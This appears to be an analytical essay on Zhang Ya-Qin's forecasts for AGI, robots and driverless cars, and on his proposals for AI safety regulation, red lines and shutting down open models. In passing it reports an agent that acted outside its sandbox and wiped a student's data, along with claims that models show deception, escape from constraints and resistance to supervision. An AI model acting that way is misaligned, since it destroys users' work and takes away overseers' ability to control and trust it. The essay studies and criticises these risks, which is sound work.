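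In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100.

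Others think AGI is already here. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman announced the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed. Johnson describes a comment in *Nature* in which four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that AI has reached human level at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Zhang Rui (2026) reports in *经济学家朱嘉明* ("The economist Zhu Jiaming") that the economist Zhu Jiaming dates the start of AGI to 2026 because he believes models passed thresholds of generality, autonomy and creativity that year. Huang Tiejun argues in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* that the earliest definition of general intelligence was about behaviour, and that today's models already pass the Turing test.

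| Forecaster | What AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Most economically valuable cognitive work (OpenAI's definition) | Already here |
| AI Futures Project | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | Everything the human mind can do | 2028–2029 |
| Zhang | Pass the new Turing test in all three domains | 2039–2045 |
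| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2047 (superforecasters) and 2050 (experts) |

Zhang's and DeepMind's forecasts differ mostly because they define AGI differently. Zhang's 2024 timetable ends in 2034 if biology is excluded, and in 2029, the last year of Hassabis's range, if robots are excluded too. The match is not exact, because Zhang described the digital stage to Chen as human-level conversation, pictures and video, which is a less demanding standard than everything the mind can do.

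The panel fits this explanation poorly. Its definition leaves out physical work and biology, which should make its date earlier than Zhang's, but its date is later. Some of the disagreement must therefore be about how fast AI will progress. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and might answer differently now.

Most of those who say AGI has arrived use a less demanding definition, but a system may still fail to meet it. Legg doubts that Astra meets even OpenAI's definition. In the trials at Epoch AI, no model reached the standard for an employee, which suggests that he is right.

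Zhang and Hassabis disagree more deeply about the order of progress. In Zhang's timetable, the three domains develop side by side, each held back by its own obstacles. Hassabis has long said that researchers will solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. If AI takes over much of the research in robotics and medicine, the physical and biological dates should move closer to the digital one. But an AI scientist would still have to wait for robots to move and patients to recover, so Zhang's obstacles would slow that research without stopping it. The time saved will depend on how much of the delay comes from thinking rather than waiting, which Zhang's intervals don't separate.

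### Forecasts that move with the calendar

A forecaster who says "in $k$ years" in year $s$ names the year $s + k$. If $k$ never changes, the forecast date moves one year later every year. This is a rolling forecast, and Zhang's prediction that robots will outnumber people is the clearest example. He said "within ten years" in spring 2024, ten years again in March 2025 and "about ten years" in October 2026, so the date has moved from 2034 to 2036.

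The AGI forecast shows the same pattern over a shorter period. Zhang estimated 15 to 20 years in both June 2024 and March 2025, which moved the range from 2039–2044 to 2040–2045, though a one-year shift in a rounded estimate proves little. In 2026 he gave new dates for robots but offered Yicai none for AGI. If general household robots are more than ten years away, as he told Hai, they will arrive after 2036, which is hard to reconcile with passing the physical test by 2034. His AGI date can still hold only because he expects biological intelligence to come later still.

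A rolling forecast can be reasonable if the event is equally likely to happen at any time, however long people have waited. If it happens at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of still waiting after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the median remaining wait is always $\ln 2/\lambda$. A constant median of 17.5 years corresponds to a chance of about 4% a year. That would suit a breakthrough that could come at any moment, but Zhang's reasons concern data, materials and costs, which should improve gradually. If they are improving, the wait should get shorter.

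The numbers in the robot forecast are also doubtful. There are more than eight billion people, so manufacturers would have to deliver an average of over 800 million robots a year for ten years, not counting replacements. Zhang argued to Chen that robots will by then cost about as much as phones, and that 80% of a robot's "brain" will be the same in every model, so everyone will want one and be able to afford it. Yet in October 2026 he said that humanoid robots cost more than ordinary families can pay and are unlikely to enter homes soon. If households don't buy them, it is hard to see where eight billion of them would go. Zhang also told Chen that people may own ten robots each in a few decades, some of them virtual. Counting software would make the forecast much easier to meet, but also much less interesting.

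Zhang gave a firmer date in his forecast about the transformer. In June 2024 he said that new technology might overturn it within five years, along with diffusion (a method of generating images from noise) and autoregression (producing output one token at a time). His main reason was that large models are inefficient. He described them as using all their resources every time they answer a question, and estimated that they were at least 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and uses only some of its neurons for each answer. He wanted new designs to improve efficiency a hundredfold.

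Developers have since addressed part of this complaint while keeping the transformer. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In his late 2025 editorial, Zhang still expected Chinese companies to explore other designs, but he set no deadline. The forecast runs until 2029, and "overturn" is ambiguous because a model can mix transformer layers with other kinds.

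### Driverless cars

Driving offers the best test of Zhang's judgement because the deadline for one of his forecasts has passed. He predicted that driverless cars would have their "ChatGPT moment" in 2025, meaning that they would match an experienced driver in one large city. Tsinghua AIR reported that he repeated the forecast at a Beijing car-industry forum in March 2025. By October 2026 he was saying that driverless cars had crossed the technical threshold.

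Yu Qian, chairman of the self-driving company QCraft, told the *China Securities Journal* in June 2026 that AI drives far worse than a human. This may not contradict Zhang's forecast, since Yu was comparing AI in the digital and physical worlds generally. Zhang's forecast would be met if the best company succeeded in a single city.

Zhang's forecast probably came true on his narrow terms. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, carried paying passengers around San Francisco throughout 2025 with nobody at the wheel, and its published crash data show far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. However, Waymo helped produce those comparisons, and they use the average driver, a lower standard than an experienced one. Waymo was also already selling driverless rides in San Francisco when Zhang made the forecast in June 2024, so he was predicting an improvement in existing technology.

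His other driving forecast, that 10% of new cars will have L4 ability in 2030, is much bolder. Zhang doesn't say whether he means China or the world. In China alone it would mean about three million cars a year, while the largest driverless-taxi fleets of 2025 had a few thousand cars each. Even if manufacturers had sold 10,000 L4 cars in China in 2026, they would have to more than quadruple sales every year to reach three million in 2030. Taxi fleets can't use that many, so ordinary buyers would have to want L4 cars and regulators would have to allow them.

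Growth needn't be that steady, since a carmaker could fit the sensors first and switch on driverless operation later with a software update. This also makes it easier to claim that the forecast came true, because a car might have L4 "ability" that its owner can't legally use. Zhang's descriptions of the remaining work vary. In the 2025 editorial he still expected a major breakthrough in perception, decision-making and control by 2030, which he called driving's "DeepSeek moment". Seven or eight months later he told Hai that the technical difficulties were basically solved and that the remaining work was mostly engineering and business.

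## From the forecasts to the case for safety work now

Zhang concludes from these forecasts that governments and researchers should start work on AI safety before the technology matures. He never sets out the argument step by step, but Tsinghua AIR's spring 2024 compilation and his June 2024 speech together contain all of its parts.

1. Large models will run underneath finance, the military and decision-making systems.
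2. Agents will act on their own, and may improve their own next version.
3. AI will spread to machines and bodies, where loss of control or misuse does more harm.
4. Rules and safety research that arrive after the technology is finished may arrive too late.

Therefore both must start now.

### Do the premises hold?

Zhang writes that risk will grow exponentially as models enter finance, the military and decision systems, but he offers no calculation. A better reason to worry is that many institutions would share the same flaw. Suppose five hospitals run five unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given week. The chance that all five fail together is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If all five run the same model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but when a shared model fails, no hospital is left to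 take the patients. If Zhang is right that at most ten foundation models will survive, this kind of failure becomes more likely.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) explains why institutions might hand over such decisions anyway. Human checking is slow and expensive, so companies and armies that keep it may lose to rivals that don't. Zhang is the eighth of the paper's 25 authors, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

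There is already some evidence for the premise about agents. In Li Xinling's report for *China Youth Daily* (2026), the Tsinghua professor Xu Ke describes a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can do damage without malice or superhuman ability. In the same report, Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at the payments company Ant Group, says one reason is that people instruct agents in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set exact boundaries.

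Zhang's third premise is right about the harm but misleading about the timing, because biological harm could come years before the biological intelligence he forecasts. His timetable puts biological intelligence last, by 2044, but a chatbot can help someone design a pathogen without any brain implant or medical robot. In April 2026 Zhang and other scientists signed a declaration in London, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing society-wide harm from AI-driven attacks"). They wrote that in two years frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems.

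The fourth premise answers a view that Zhang attributes to some in the industry, that engineers should finish the technology and governments should regulate it afterwards. The London signatories give an example of the cost of waiting. They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level abilities in cyberattack within a year, and thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. (Zhang is one of them, so this isn't independent support.)

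Governments can also regulate too early and target the wrong thing. In 2024, Zhang's example of a model that needed regulation was Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Rules written for Sora would do little about a model that helps people attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues sensibly propose that governments pass rules that take effect automatically when a model reaches a set level of ability. Governments could then write rules without having to guess the next product or agree on when it will arrive.

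### Three classes of risk, and a doubling

In the spring 2024 text, Zhang sorts the risks into three classes. The first is information risk, which covers faked voices, pictures and video, such as imitations of Biden and Trump during the US presidential campaign. The second is loss of control or misuse once AI has spread to the physical and biological domains. The third is existential risk, which he ranks alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics.

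These classes overlap, since an engineered pandemic could belong to either of the last two. By June 2026, according to 中金在线, Zhang was instead speaking of technical, human and systemic risks. His new list resembles the one in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which IISD, a Canadian research institute, summarises as malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. Sorting risks by cause is more useful because it shows who has to act. For example, a developer can fix a malfunction, but stopping a terrorist also takes police and border controls.

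The comparison with nuclear weapons and pandemics probably comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that Zhang signed. But its signatories only asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang makes the stronger claim that AI may bring a risk of comparable size, and he gives no estimate for it.

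The nuclear comparison also makes control look easier than it is. Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the Oxford statement of 2023 alongside Zhang Ya-Qin, told Yicai in September 2026 that satellites and seismometers can detect nuclear tests, and that a limited number of mostly state bodies carry them out. AI models are software, and many competing companies build them.

In his 2025 editorial, Zhang writes that as agents spread, their complexity and potential harm will grow "at a doubling speed". He gives no source, unit or period, so he could mean that agents double the risk once or that the risk keeps doubling. No measurement supports either reading. Researchers mostly measure what models can do. For example, Paris Peace Forum (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for a measure of AI's cyber abilities in early 2026, down from an estimated eight months in late 2025. The safety organisation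 Concordia AI monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies for five types of risk, but the *Economic Information Daily* (2026) reports no overall rate of growth in risk.

It helps to write the expected harm per year as

$$R = N\,p\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $p$ is the chance that any one of them causes a serious incident in a year, and $h$ is the average harm of an incident. The industry projection that TechNode reported has the number of active agents in China growing about fortyfold by 2030. If that takes four years, and $p$ and $h$ stay the same, $R$ doubles about every nine months. So Zhang's claim isn't absurd, but this doubling comes entirely from counting agents. Safety research exists to lower $p$, and nobody knows $p$ well enough to say whether it is rising or falling.

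Zhang also writes in the editorial that the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields has risen from "low" to "medium", but he does not say which scale he is using. OpenAI used the same words to rate its own models, and on its scale "medium" was already out of date, because in July 2025 OpenAI had decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology and chemistry.

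### The proposals and the forecasts behind them

Zhang rarely says which forecast a proposal answers, but most of the pairs are easy to find.

| Proposal | What Zhang asks for | Forecast behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered rules | Light regulation for ordinary models; limits on use and compulsory testing for frontier models | Foundation models will underlie critical systems |
| Labels and a responsible party | Labels on AI content and digital humans; a person or company answerable for every agent and robot | Agents will replace most apps, and robots will outnumber people |
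| Risk research | At least 10% of investment in large models | Models will keep improving with scale |
| Registration | Compulsory above a capability threshold, including for open copies | Most models will be open |
| Red lines with shutdown | No copying or self-improvement without human approval, no seeking of power; immediate closure of every copy of a model that crosses a line | Agents will improve their own next version |
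| International coordination | Common standards, joint laboratories and a coordination mechanism | Chinese and American companies will own the surviving foundation models |

The most practical of these is the rule that a robot, which Zhang treats as a subordinate, must always map to a legal person, so that a victim knows whom to sue. Yu Rui, a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security, called in October 2026 for agents to have traceable digital identities, also arguing that an agent can't bear legal responsibility itself.

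But several people may be responsible for one agent. If a travel agent built by a start-up on Alibaba's model books the wrong flight because a hotel's agent misled it, Zhang's rule doesn't settle who pays. Zhao Zhiguo, formerly chief engineer at China's industry ministry, suggests a better version in *Economic Daily* (2026), with separate duties for those who develop, deploy and operate an agent, and stricter rules for high-risk agents.

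Labels are easy to add, but Zhang himself compares them to the labels on online advertisements, which have become harder to see over the years.

The red line on self-improvement is in tension with his forecast that agents will upgrade themselves. The two are compatible if a person approves every new version. But as agents do more of the work, that person will understand less of each version they approve.

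### The statements Zhang signed

Some of these proposals came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao convened near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the statement they signed. The statement's Chinese version includes, almost word for word, the passages on registration and shutdown that AIR later printed among Zhang's views. The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and independent auditors to examine frontier models, two useful measures missing from Zhang's own lists.

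The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

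Zhang's June speech gives only the lines on self-copying and power, followed by an ellipsis.

Zhang continued to sign statements on AI safety. Futurism names him among the signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024), who wanted developers to prove to their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. He also signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, whose signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. He then signed Iliadis and Segerie's *We urgently call for international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks* (2025), which gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an international agreement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that he signed the London text.

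In the Oxford and Beijing statements and the paper with Bengio and colleagues, Zhang joined calls for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In June 2024, less than three weeks after *Science* published the paper, he asked on his own for 10% or more.

But the two figures are shares of different things. Zhang's 10% applies to all investment in large models, which could include chips and data centres. If it does, a company that spends 1 billion yuan on research and 4 billion on data centres would owe 500 million under his rule and 333 million under the joint one. A university laboratory that buys few chips would owe far less under his rule than under the joint one. If he means research budgets alone, he has cut the demand by more than two thirds without explaining why. Even 10% would probably be a large increase, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that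 only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

### Why hurry if AGI is 15 to 20 years away?

If a danger is $T$ years away and preparing for it takes $L$ years, people can wait $T - L$ years to start. Someone who sees AGI as the danger, expects it in 17 years, and allows ten years for preparation could reasonably wait seven years. Zhang's premises, however, concern agents and where companies deploy models. Companies already sell agents, so $T$ is close to zero and preparation is already late.

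This reply works better for fraud, cyberattacks and faulty robots than for existential risk, which the Oxford signatories placed only "in the coming decades". For existential risk, the case for starting now depends on how long the research takes. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. Their argument is persuasive for light requirements such as registration and testing, but less so for measures that would keep a useful medical model off the market for years.

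Shorter forecasts raise the opposite problem. If Demis Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, a doctoral student who starts on safety research in 2027 will probably graduate too late to help. Zhang's tiers and red lines would still work, because they depend on what a model can do, not the date. His research funding and international laboratories would not have time to achieve much. Bengio and colleagues go further than his list and want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development.

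Zhang has also gone further than his 2024 programme, at least by signing a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists him as a signatory. *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports that the signatories called for a halt to developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and full scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable. His 2024 programme includes no such halt. If the shorter forecasts are right, that programme is too small. By signing, he seems to have accepted at least part of the remedy.

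### Can anyone shut down an open model?

Zhang wants governments to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model, but he also expects 80% of models to be open, which would make that very hard. If $n$ people hold copies and the authorities have an independent chance $q$ of shutting down each one, the chance of shutting them all down is $q^n$. With 500 copies and a 99% chance of shutting down each one, that is below 1%.

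Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, shows the difficulty. Chen and Gu (2026) report in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that anyone can download it. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running it at full speed, however, takes a rack of expensive chips. A government that monitors data centres, as the Oxford signatories proposed, could therefore stop most large-scale use even without finding every hard drive. But this works only for large models, and Zhang also expects small ones to run on phones, cars and glasses.

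Most of the control over open models therefore has to come before release. The London signatories call frontier open releases irreversible, and want developers to test such models first, delay release where necessary and remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They admit that filtering can only slow the spread of dangerous biological abilities. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports Chinese developers' argument that open models also have defensive uses, since security teams can inspect and modify them. None of this rules out Zhang's forecast of an 80% open industry, but his shutdown rule needs an exception for open models or a much earlier deadline.

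### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks talk of an AI threat is a way to attract capital. Xiao (2026), in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* ("WAIC 2026: Zhu Songchun"), reports a July speech in which Zhu called such talk "Oppenheimer-style marketing". The charge is partly persuasive, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, includes the related complaint that the American focus on existential risk from frontier models makes US companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

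It fits Zhang badly because, although he has a stake in AI companies through AIR, compulsory registration, testing and a 10% levy would cost such companies money. The warnings also do not come only from people with shares to sell. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao and Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zhu also has something to promote, a design for AGI that he presents as an alternative to large language models.

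Zhu's better argument is that language models have no motives of their own. This may be true, but a criminal can supply the motive, and Xu's student lost the data with no motive involved. Zhang Hongjiang says an incident in July 2026 may have crossed some of the Beijing red lines.

### The lovable, obedient tiger

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, compares developing AI to raising a tiger. In June 2026 Zhang told Yang Lan that the world belongs to optimists, and that he was confident people could make AI a lovable, obedient tiger.

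This is consistent with his warnings, since he can believe that safety work will succeed and still insist that someone has to do it. In his November 2025 keynote, Zhang said he was "very optimistic" about what AI could do for the world, but added that it could hurt people if they took the wrong direction.

His confidence is harder to reconcile with the evidence he cites. In the 2025 editorial he wrote that deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human supervision were becoming more prominent in new models, while the world's ability to govern AI was weakening. He and his co-authors also wrote in *Science* that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problem in time. He hasn't said what, if anything, changed his mind.

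Obedience would also solve only part of the problem, because an obedient AI would follow harmful orders too. The London declaration is almost entirely about people who give such orders. In 2024 Zhang had described a different goal, a "kind" AI that shares human values. A kind AI would sometimes have to refuse an order, but he doesn't say when.
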